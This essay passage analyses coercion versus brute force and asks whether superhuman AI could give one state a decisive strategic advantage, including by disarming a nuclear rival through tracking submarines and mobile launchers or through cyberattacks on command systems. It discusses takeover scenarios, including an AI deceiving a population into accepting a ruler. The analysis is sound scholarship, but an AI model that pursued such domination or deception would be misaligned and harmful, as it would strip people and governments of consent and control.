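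Coding the Cuban missile crisis as an American success does not settle whether nuclear superiority caused it. The United States had many more warheads than the Soviet Union in 1962, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, which fits Kroenig's theory. But the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and it promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann define success only by what the target gave up, so this bargain appears even on their strict list as a complete American win. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, take the crisis as evidence against the value of superiority. They think people who defend superiority confuse deterrence with compellence and expect weapons built to prevent a catastrophe to extract concessions as well.

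### Land that changed hands

A state carries out a fait accompli when it takes something quickly and leaves the other side to accept the loss or escalate. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that states seized territory this way 112 times between 1918 and 2016, and that they have overwhelmingly relied on the fait accompli rather than coercion to gain land. Altman has since extended the data to 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, according to a description of his book *Taking Territory* from the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then they have more often grabbed a small area and tried to avoid a war.

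Each of the 112 faits accomplis relied only partly on brute force. Soldiers can occupy a small island without anyone's permission, but a challenger who hopes to avoid a war also needs the victim not to fight for it. That restraint is a form of compliance. The challenger relies on the victim deciding that the island isn't worth a fight, which is deterrence, usually without an explicit threat. But the challenger doesn't have to make the victim do anything, such as sign an agreement or publicly withdraw its troops.

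The gamble often fails. According to the Dickey Center's account, misjudged seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. The 1982 Falklands dispute involved both seizures and threats. Argentina took the islands from Britain, a nuclear power, and expected Britain to accept the loss. Britain demanded that the Argentine troops leave, but they stayed, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's list includes this demand among the failed threats of the nuclear era. Britain then sent a fleet and took the islands back. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 went much the same way. In both disputes, the territory changed hands twice, each time through seizure rather than the threat of force.

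Counting events also gives the seizure of a border post the same weight as the seizure of a province. Some gains made by threat were very large. In 1938, Germany got the Sudetenland, with about three million people, from Czechoslovakia without a battle. Coercion would probably look more successful if gains were compared by area or population instead of by number of cases. A count of successful seizures also can't show how often seizure works, because that requires the number of attempts too.

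### War aims that depend on the other side

Patricia Sullivan's work on military interventions comes closest to testing Schelling's distinction. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), she asks why very strong states often fail to achieve even limited aims against much weaker ones. She argues that strength matters most when a state can achieve its aim without the target's compliance, while the two sides' willingness to bear losses matters more when the aim depends on that compliance.

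Before a war, a government can estimate fairly well whether it can defeat an army, because it can count tanks and aircraft. It is much harder to estimate how much suffering a population or an insurgent movement will endure before it cooperates. Sullivan therefore expects strong states to underestimate what victory will require when their aims depend on compliance, and to enter wars they would have avoided had they known. A commander who wants a fortress to open its gates has the same difficulty estimating how much the defenders will endure.

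The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* reports figures from her 2008 article. Major powers' interventions for aims they could reach with brute force lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Interventions whose aims depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and the intervening state eventually achieved its main political objective less than half the time.

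A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch covered 126 military operations by major powers since the Second World War. According to the summary in World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, the major powers almost always succeeded when they wanted to overthrow a foreign government or defend an ally, but less than a third of the time when they wanted to impose policies. The gap is wider than in the 2008 study but runs in the same direction, and the two studies may well divide up the aims differently.

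The obvious difficulty is deciding what a war was for. In the University of Georgia's *Power Play*, a feature on her research, Sullivan treats driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing Saddam Hussein in 2003 as brute-force aims, which the United States achieved fairly quickly. She treats stopping sectarian violence and building support for the new Iraqi government as aims that needed compliance, and these went much worse. But the United States overthrew Saddam because it wanted a stable and friendly Iraq, and the fall of Baghdad was a step towards that. Counting the overthrow as a separate success makes brute force look better than it was for the people who chose the war. Separating the aims also shows quite precisely where the war failed, which was at the point where further progress depended on Iraqis' cooperation.

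The two groups of wars may differ in other ways. Governments choose which wars to fight, and an aim that force alone can achieve may be easier. Long wars are also more likely to end badly for an intervening democracy, whatever their aim. Sullivan's percentages therefore don't show how much changing a given war's aims would improve its chances of success. Comparing her 75 per cent with Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20 or 32 per cent also doesn't show that force works two or three times as well as threats, because her figures cover wars that a major power had already decided to fight, while theirs cover demands that a government may have made in the hope of avoiding a fight.

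### Threats that nobody had to make

A selection effect distorts a comparison when the process that puts cases on a list also affects how they end, and data on threats are especially prone to this. If a weak government knows that its neighbour is dangerous, it may settle a dispute before the neighbour makes a threat, and no database of threats will include the settlement. The disputes that do reach an open threat are those in which the target had already decided to resist an opponent it knew to be strong.

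A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 states without nuclear weapons each threaten a neighbour to get something, and 32 succeed. Suppose 100 nuclear states want similar things from their neighbours. Thirty of the neighbours give in without an open threat. The nuclear states threaten the other 70, and 14 of them, or 20 per cent, give in. The nuclear states have succeeded 44 times and the others 32 times, so nuclear weapons have helped. A researcher who looks only at open threats would compare 20 per cent with 32 per cent and conclude that nuclear weapons don't help.

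Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this problem. Territory and leadership, which governments usually care about most, were at issue in 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. One would expect the opposite if nuclear states saved their threats for the hardest disputes. Many of the failed threats were also over things the target could have conceded with little harm to itself. North Korea, for example, could have released the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, in 1968 without becoming any less secure. Sechser and Fuhrmann also used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will succeed, and nuclear weapons still made no clear difference.

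These checks make the selection story less likely but can't rule it out. A model can adjust only for what has been measured, and nobody measures the concessions governments made privately or the demands they no longer expected because they had already changed their policy. "Territory" and "policy" are also rough measures of how much a government cared about a dispute. For example, releasing the *Pueblo*'s crew at once might have done little harm to North Korea's security but considerable harm to its pride.

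Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected selection. They distinguish crises that the target could foresee and avoid from threats that took it by surprise. A government that enters a foreseeable crisis is probably about as determined and capable as its opponent, because otherwise one of them would have backed out. The balance of weapons then won't predict who wins, because both sides took it into account beforehand, and the result depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. A surprised target had no chance to back out beforehand. This argument also weakens Kroenig's evidence, since the crises he studied were selected in the same way.

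Selection can also inflate the success rate of threats, because governments keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail. The overall bias is still probably against threats, at least in comparison with seizure. Historians notice when an army takes an island, but they can miss a successful threat if the government that gave up an island out of fear describes the result as a friendly settlement.

### If a state could suddenly seize more

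Suppose superhuman AI improved one state's armed forces so much within a year or two that they could take things that used to be out of reach. Altman's record suggests that the state would take land more often than demand it. It might also take more at a time. Challengers since 1945 have tended to keep their seizures small to avoid war, and a government that no longer feared war would have less reason to limit itself to, say, an island.

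If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right about what makes threats work, a state whose advanced AI made seizure easier should also make more effective threats, because nuclear challengers have lacked the ability to seize what they demanded. But Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990 and the Taliban in 2001 all refused demands from opponents that were clearly able to invade. Weak states sometimes refuse because they expect one concession to bring further demands. At first, then, we should expect other governments to reject ultimatums and the state to respond with seizures, particularly because those governments would have entered their disputes with an outdated view of the balance of power. If Downes and Glaser are right, more governments would settle or avoid disputes in advance as they learned how the balance had changed. Open threats and land grabs could then become less common while the state's power over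 its neighbours was still growing.

This forecast extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the targets in these studies were mostly much weaker than the states that threatened or invaded them, and no challenger could safely disarm a nuclear-armed great power.

Extra strength would probably help least with aims that depend on compliance. The major powers in Sullivan's data were usually far stronger than the countries they intervened in, but they still failed more often than not when they needed those countries to cooperate. An even stronger American army would have reached Baghdad sooner in 2003, but the United States would have faced the same sectarian violence and still needed Iraqis to stop fighting each other and accept the new government. A state with a new advantage in force might even fail to get compliance more often, if easy victories over armies led it to start more wars that require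 it.

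## Which aims could superhuman AI let a state achieve without a rival's consent?

The major powers in the wars Sullivan studied were usually far stronger than their opponents. Some writers on AI expect superhuman AI to put even a nuclear-armed great power in the weaker position. Nuclear weapons made each side afraid of what the other might choose to do, but superhuman AI might make a rival's choices irrelevant. In that case, the leading state could keep the rival's missiles from launching, overcome its army, and use machines to do any work its people refused to do. It could then take what it wanted without needing to threaten anyone.

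### From domination to monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, summarizes it as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. Bostrom asks separately whether the leader would go on to create a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

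In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applies the idea to the United States and China. He predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War to illustrate a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The American-led coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis and destroying over 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He also thinks the leader could probably destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before the adversary used it.

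In the Gulf War, the coalition was strong enough to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after a 100-hour ground war, but it did not gain control of Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s looking for Iraq's banned weapons, and they needed Iraqi officials to open buildings and hand over records.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a post on a personal blog, compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts Dubach examines had come true or looked on course, but most of the political ones hadn't. For example, the US government did not take over the AI companies, and it loosened chip export controls, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. The successful forecasts concern things like computing power, benchmark scores and electricity supply, so they lend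 little support to his claim about nuclear deterrents.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a threatened state would sabotage the leading AI project before this happened.

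They also compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who overran the Aztec empire. Commenters on KatjaGrace's summary had already argued about this comparison. One called the Spanish conquests a clear case of decisive advantage, because a few hundred men twice conquered a large empire. Others replied that the Spaniards took leaders hostage, brought diseases the local people had no immunity to, and were joined by many discontented locals who fought alongside them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that a powerful AI would find human allies too. That is plausible, but allies have to choose to help, so a conquest that relies on them takes more than brute force.

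"World domination" is hard to test, so pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower standard. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. A bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity would therefore not give a democracy this advantage, because its government would never use it. The standard also requires much less than domination, because the leading state doesn't have to make anyone work for it.

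### What each aim has needed

AI could reduce a state's dependence on the other side by overpowering people who resist, replacing the work they withhold, or making what they control no longer worth having. The table applies these possibilities to nine aims.

| Aim | Compliance it has needed | How AI might remove the need | What would still depend on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy a country | None | Overpower its defences | Nothing |
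| Expel people | None if the attacker physically removes them; otherwise they have to leave | Overpower those who stay | Nothing |
| Seize land | The loser has to stop fighting for it, or the winner has to keep guarding it | Overpower every counterattack | Nothing, as long as the guard holds |
| Disarm a rival | Soldiers give up their weapons and officials reveal hidden ones | Find and destroy the weapons without help | Nothing, if the search is complete |
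| Stop a weapons or AI programme | Scientists stop work and don't start again | Destroy the facilities and watch for new ones, or advance so far that the programme no longer matters | Restraint wherever the leader can't see |
| Extract resources | People mine, transport and don't sabotage | Replace the workers, or invent a substitute for the resource | Little, if machines can work and guard the site |
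| Extract skilled work | Experts think hard and honestly for the victor | Replace the experts, so that their work is not worth extracting | Anything that only they know |
| Govern a population | Most people follow most rules, and local officials enforce them | Replace the officials and overpower open resistance | Everyday obedience |
| Obtain recognition or a treaty | A government agrees and keeps to the agreement | Make the agreement less useful | The agreement itself |

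The first few aims have always been open to anyone strong enough. Schelling illustrates this in *The Diplomacy of Violence* with two strategies that historians attribute to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Mongols killed the people they defeated, on the theory that the vanquished could never be friends of the victors. Later he forced captives to march in front of his army, so that the defenders would have to kill their own women, children and old men to resist. The massacres required nothing from the victims, while the use of captives worked only if the defenders cared about them enough to give way.

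Whether a state could take resources and skilled work by force depends largely on how completely AI can replace people. Taiwan, for example, makes many of the world's most advanced AI chips. An invader could seize the factories, if they survived the fighting, but it would get no chips unless engineers kept the machines running and foreign suppliers kept delivering parts. An invader whose AI could do the engineers' work would need them less. But if its AI and robots could do all of that work, it could probably also build factories at home, and would have less reason to invade. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, making a country's power depend more on its chips and less on the size of its population. If they are right, states would have less and less reason to conquer a country for its workforce.

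Land, energy, minerals and safety from rivals would keep their value for longer. Safety is probably the aim that best suits an AI leader, since by pimpale's standard the leader only needs to stop other people's programmes. A state can bomb a data centre without anyone's help, but scientists still know how to build another. The leader has to keep them from ever succeeding, so it would have to watch every place where they might work, persuade them to give up, or stay so far ahead that their success would make no difference. Pimpale also lists another route to decisive advantage, an international AI project under a treaty that punishes countries for defecting. That is coercion, because the other countries obey to avoid punishment.

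Governing people is a different problem from defeating them. Schelling retells a story from Xenophon, a Greek soldier who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian leader. The army had dispersed the enemy and occupied the land, but the inhabitants had fled to the hills, and the leader wanted them to return and live under his rule. He burned some villages and sent prisoners to say that he would burn the rest, along with the crops, if people stayed away. He could have kept the empty land by force, but he needed a threat to get subjects. A state that led in AI could watch its subjects far more closely than he could, and perhaps control their movements, but how useful that would be depends on what the state wants from them.

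### What force cannot seize

Recognition of a conquest has to come from another government, which agrees to stop contesting it and to deal with the new rulers over the territory. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and set up a government there the next year, but most countries refused to recognize it, and the Japanese army could do nothing in Manchuria to change their minds. Threats can sometimes make a government sign an agreement recognizing a conquest. A conqueror can also install a friendly government and sign a treaty with it, but that secures only the agreement of people it chose itself, and the deposed government and third countries may still refuse to recognize the conquest.

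Willing cooperation is even harder to get, because cooperation extracted by force or threats is not willing. AI might win some of it by persuasion, and pimpale lists "social engineering" as one possible route to a decisive advantage. A population that an AI persuades to welcome a new ruler has still made a choice, even if the AI deceived it. Such persuasion falls outside Schelling's distinction, since the ruler neither overpowers people nor threatens them, and it may be the most worrying way around the need for consent.

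AI can also make recognition matter less. One practical benefit of a peace treaty is that the loser stops trying to get its land back, so the winner can send its soldiers home. If machines could guard a border indefinitely at little cost, the winner might not care whether the loser ever accepted the new border. The winner would still lack recognition and the things that depend on it, such as other countries' readiness to trade with and invest in the territory.

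### Two conditions for brute force

Suppose a state that leads in AI wants a strip of land that belongs to a nuclear-armed rival. The leading state's machines can take and hold the land without anyone's cooperation. But if the rival can still destroy the leading state's cities, the plan works only if the rival chooses not to retaliate. To succeed by brute force alone, the leading state must also be able to block retaliation.

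Suppose the leader has blocked retaliation and wants the rival's hospitals and power stations to keep running under its control. The staff can still refuse to work. Brute force will therefore succeed only if the aim doesn't depend on the other side's work or obedience, either because it never did or because the leader has found a replacement.

To achieve an aim without a nuclear rival's consent, a state must need no help from the rival and be able to block its retaliation. If the leading state can block retaliation but still needs people to obey, it has to coerce them. If it needs no help but the rival can retaliate, it is attempting a fait accompli and gambling that the rival will accept the loss, which may be a good bet if the loss is small. Subnuclear dominance leaves the leading state in this second position at best, because the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic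 monopoly would block retaliation, but the leading state would still need some other way to get the rival's people to work and obey.

According to Pimpale, retaliation requires that the victim's leaders be able and willing to order it, that enough weapons survive to carry it out, and that the damage matter to the attacker. An attacker only has to defeat one of these requirements, by killing the leaders, destroying the weapons, or protecting itself with shelters and missile defences. Whether the damage matters depends partly on the attacker's values. A dictator who doesn't care how many of his citizens die may attack when a democratic government in the same position would not.

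Blocking most of the retaliation may not be enough. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and thinks an attempt with, say, miniature drones might leave the victim dozens of warheads to launch. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to achieve its strategic objectives against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no losses. A state that wins a war but loses ten cities has shown a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one. Few governments would accept such losses for a strip of land, though some might if they thought their survival was at stake. The leading state would therefore need to block retaliation more completely for a minor aim than for a vital one, unless the rival was unlikely to use nuclear weapons over the minor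 one.

Pimpale also separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that work only while they are secret. The secret ones are useless as threats, because a threat would reveal them. For example, a leading state that had found a hidden flaw in a rival's missile controls would have to disarm the rival before making demands.

### How large a lead, and for how long

Both conditions depend on how far ahead the leading state is and whether it stays ahead long enough to act. Delaney argues that if China's AI always remained nearly as good as America's, the United States would be unlikely to disempower China, however capable both systems became. He rejects the idea that there is a level of AI capability that would make the first country to reach it supreme, even if it got there only a week early.

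According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom found that leading projects in several historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argued that even a lead this short could become decisive if progress accelerated. Suppose two AI projects follow the same path six months apart. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If instead the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the leader is twice as capable after eighteen months and more than eight times as capable about five months later, although the follower is still six months behind. No real technology could keep this up for long, since the doublings would soon take minutes, but a short burst might be enough to make the lead decisive.

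The main question is whether AI improvement can sustain itself, with each generation of AI speeding up the research that produces the next. Pimpale cites time horizons published by METR, which measures AI capabilities, as evidence of exponential progress. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a rival six months behind the leader would have a time horizon about a quarter as long. The doubling time since 2019 was more than twice as long, so progress has sped up. But companies were also spending much more on computing, so the faster pace doesn't show that AI was driving its own improvement. METR has since warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above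 16 hours, so further acceleration would be hard to detect with this measure.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in the same summary that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely. This is a good argument against a small company taking over the world, but a weaker one against a large state doing so. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need only a little more than a threefold increase to outproduce everyone else. Situational Awareness suggests that automation could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year and the others by 3, it would still take nearly five years to overtake the rest combined,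 which would give rivals time to respond.

Rivals can also copy advances in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1, a model that does more computing while it works out an answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to use. The lag for this important technique was about four months. Dubach contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Governments can control those materials, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. A secret military system would be harder to imitate than a public product. Delaney notes that stolen weights are also less useful to a country with too few chips to run them. But governments don't always protect an advantage in chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell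 powerful H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), makes the broadest case against a sudden advantage. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one side could impose its will. Scientists would also have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the products, which could take years. He argues that states should use this time to become more resilient and keep an assured ability to retaliate, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War.

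His point about production is persuasive for drones and missile defences, which states have to build in large numbers, but less so for cyberattacks, which need few new factories. He also gives little evidence that progress will be gradual, and even gradual progress can leave one side far behind if the other takes each step faster. Uneven progress may also help the leader, since an AI that is mediocre at biology but exceptionally good at finding submarines could upset the nuclear balance on its own.

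A state may also find it hard to know whether it is ahead, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive samples from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior American officials didn't believe the result at first. The article argues that nothing similar would be likely to reveal a rival's first superintelligence. It also expects AI to help states hide their weapons as well as find them, so any lead in this contest may be brief and hard to judge at the time. A government planning a disarming attack would have to judge its lead correctly in advance. Otherwise, it might not learn that its rival had secretly caught up until the rival retaliated with its surviving missiles.

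## Could AI take away a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate?

A state that leads in AI would have to disarm a nuclear rival before it could safely take anything the rival would fight a nuclear war to keep. Threats probably won't disarm the rival, because few governments would hand over the weapons that protect them from the next threat. The leading state would need to use force, and that force would have to leave the rival unable to retaliate, even if its government decided to.

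An attacker could take away a rival's ability to retaliate in three ways: finding and destroying its weapons, disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, or intercepting its missiles after launch. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, who described these methods in an interview recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, doubt that AI will make any of them reliable enough. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make them cheap enough to use together.

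### How complete the attack must be

China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post on AI and deterrence. The US Defense Department has projected that it will have more than 1,000 by 2030, and the United States and Russia have several thousand each. If an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, an average of 30 survive. If missile defences stop 90 per cent of those, an average of 3 get through. Each warhead therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving both the attack and the defences. If the 600 outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through and the attacker escapes retaliation altogether is 0.995^600, or about 5 per cent.

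The table shows how demanding this standard is for an attack on 100 independent targets with no missile defence behind it.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In a real attack, many of the outcomes would depend on each other. A submarine is a single target that can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's count. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking a submarine with 200 warheads, an average of 10 survive, but the actual result is either none or all 200.

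All parts of an attack can fail together if they rely on the same software. Suppose an AI locates a rival's 600 warheads, and missiles destroy 99.9 per cent of what it locates, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival has fooled the AI completely and the missiles hit only decoys. On average about 13 warheads survive, and about 12 of them come from the case in which the AI was fooled, so more accurate missiles would barely change that average. The attacker would face either almost no surviving warheads or all 600, which a defence built to catch 30 could not stop.

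An attacker can estimate how often its missiles miss by firing them at a test range, but it has no comparable way to estimate the chance that the rival has fooled its AI, because only the real attack would reveal the deception. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The AI could run millions of simulated attacks, but the simulations would contain its own mistakes about China. Watching the rival in peacetime would help somewhat. A navy that claims to be following submarines can check whether they return to port when it expects them to, but it can't rehearse destroying them all within minutes while the rival does everything it can to stop the attack.

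How many retaliatory warheads an attacker could tolerate is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think it hardly matters whether an attack destroys 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remainder would still devastate the United States. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That view makes the most sense for a government that believes nuclear war is coming anyway.

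### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks, which can move between hiding places. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching this material and could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bombard. A truck that travels at 60 km an hour and was last seen half an hour ago could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, compared with about 110 if it was seen six minutes ago. The area grows with the square of the delay, so if faster image processing cuts the delay by a factor of five, the area shrinks by a factor of 25.

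The area also grows with the square of the truck's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the area the attacker must cover. Driving faster needs no advanced technology, though it makes accidents more likely. Defenders can also hang netting over roads or build decoys. In a crisis they could shoot down satellites and move the launchers through the gaps in coverage, but this could provoke an attack. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

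Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. An AI with information about how image-recognition systems work could design decoys to fool them. The attacker would then have to be confident that it had seen through every deception, including types it hadn't anticipated.

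Pimpale thinks an attacker could avoid most of this search by striking without warning in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most missile submarines are in port, so the attacker would mainly have to locate a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival could launch. But this works only if the rival suspects nothing. A government that saw hundreds of new radar satellites overhead would have good reason to keep more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, even though both are expensive.

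### Submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater, but the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines make very little noise. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

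A submarine search network has to classify each faint signal as a submarine or noise. Making the network more sensitive means it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. Stefanick says a search may involve thousands or millions of these decisions an hour. A network that made a million an hour and mistook noise for a submarine once in every 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms an hour while looking for perhaps a handful of real submarines. AI could reduce both kinds of error, but it can't recover information that the ocean has scrambled on the way to the sensor.

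Submarines also move. A ship that sweeps an area in strips will eventually come across a stationary submarine, but a moving one may slip into water that the ship has already covered. If a complete sweep takes time T, the standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding the submarine by time t as

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Enough searching to cover the area once gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, and enough to cover it three times gives a 95 per cent chance. Reaching 99 per cent requires covering it nearly five times, and no amount of searching makes detection certain. These figures assume a perfect sensor that never raises a false alarm. The attacker must also keep track of each submarine it finds while it looks for the rest.

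Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Sanchez examined technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and new kinds of sonar, and found that only AI that analyses sounds picked up by listening devices improved detection, and only gradually. Pimpale thinks satellites are more promising. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and he thinks lasers could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. Stefanick agrees that radar can detect wakes in some conditions, but he finds no available evidence that this works reliably against deep, slow submarines in the open ocean. A submarine can therefore make radar detection harder by slowing down and diving deeper.

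Others expect much faster change. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that AI could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. According to Asia Times, some Chinese articles claim that a network of sensors could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, respond that the network would need many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target submarines. Even if the claim were true, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived. China's Transparent Oceans programme may be further along than outsiders know. Horowitz (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission, called his conclusions about it tentative because so little public information exists.

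Sensors also help defenders, because they are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near an enemy's. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, write that America's adversaries have already installed sensor networks in the waters where their submarines patrol, backed by aircraft, ships and mines. Stefanick therefore expects protection to improve faster than the threat over the next twenty years. But this protection ties down ships and attack submarines that Russia and China could use elsewhere. American missile submarines roam tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean and mostly don't need escorts.

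However, the American trailing of Soviet submarines during the Cold War shows that one side can gain a long-lasting advantage. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* dates the practice from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. The advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s, after an American spy ring told the Soviet Union how noisy its submarines were and Soviet builders learned to make them quieter. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union did not fully understand how exposed its submarines were. An AI advantage in analysing sonar recordings could stay hidden in the same way, because the sensors would look the same.

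In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and a century of research would also yield quieter engines and better decoys. But a navy can update a sensor network's software much faster than it can replace a submarine. This is a better reason to doubt Stefanick's twenty-year forecast than any particular sensor is.

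### Launch orders

An attacker might not have to find a rival's weapons if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. More than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, connect the US president with the nuclear forces. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would help little against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying the bunker rather than finding it.

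Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, and also the hardest for outsiders to assess. Malicious code might blind the warning systems or stop orders from getting through. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that it can't attack the weapons directly, because they aren't networked. To be ready at the right moment, the code would probably have to sit unnoticed for a long time in some of the world's best-protected networks. If the defender found it, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The attacker also couldn't test the code on the real network, and a copy would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system.

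Cyber tests of AI models measure much easier tasks than taking away a rival's ability to retaliate. The UK government's AI Security Institute and AI developers test whether models can find software flaws, write code to exploit them, and work their way through simulated computer networks. These skills have improved quickly. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a demonstration that AI can discover vulnerabilities. But he thinks an attacker probably could not hack a nuclear warning system outright, and expects AI to be more useful for causing delay and confusion, or for making the defender doubt its own warnings.

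A success rate in one of these tests also means something different from a success rate in a disarming attack. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 30 per cent of its attempts. At that rate, a criminal who can keep trying would have a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. But a state that wants to disarm its rival has to disable every important link at the same moment, on the first attempt. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each of five links, it disables all five only 59 per cent of the time. Evaluators also know what is in the network they built, whereas nuclear command systems include old and isolated equipment that an attacker may know little about. So even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a model could stop a nuclear launch.

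Disabling the whole network still might not be enough. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack appeared to have destroyed the leadership. If a country has such arrangements, cutting off its leaders could cause the retaliation that the attacker was trying to prevent. It might also kill the people who could order a surrender, whom Schelling thought an attacker should want alive.

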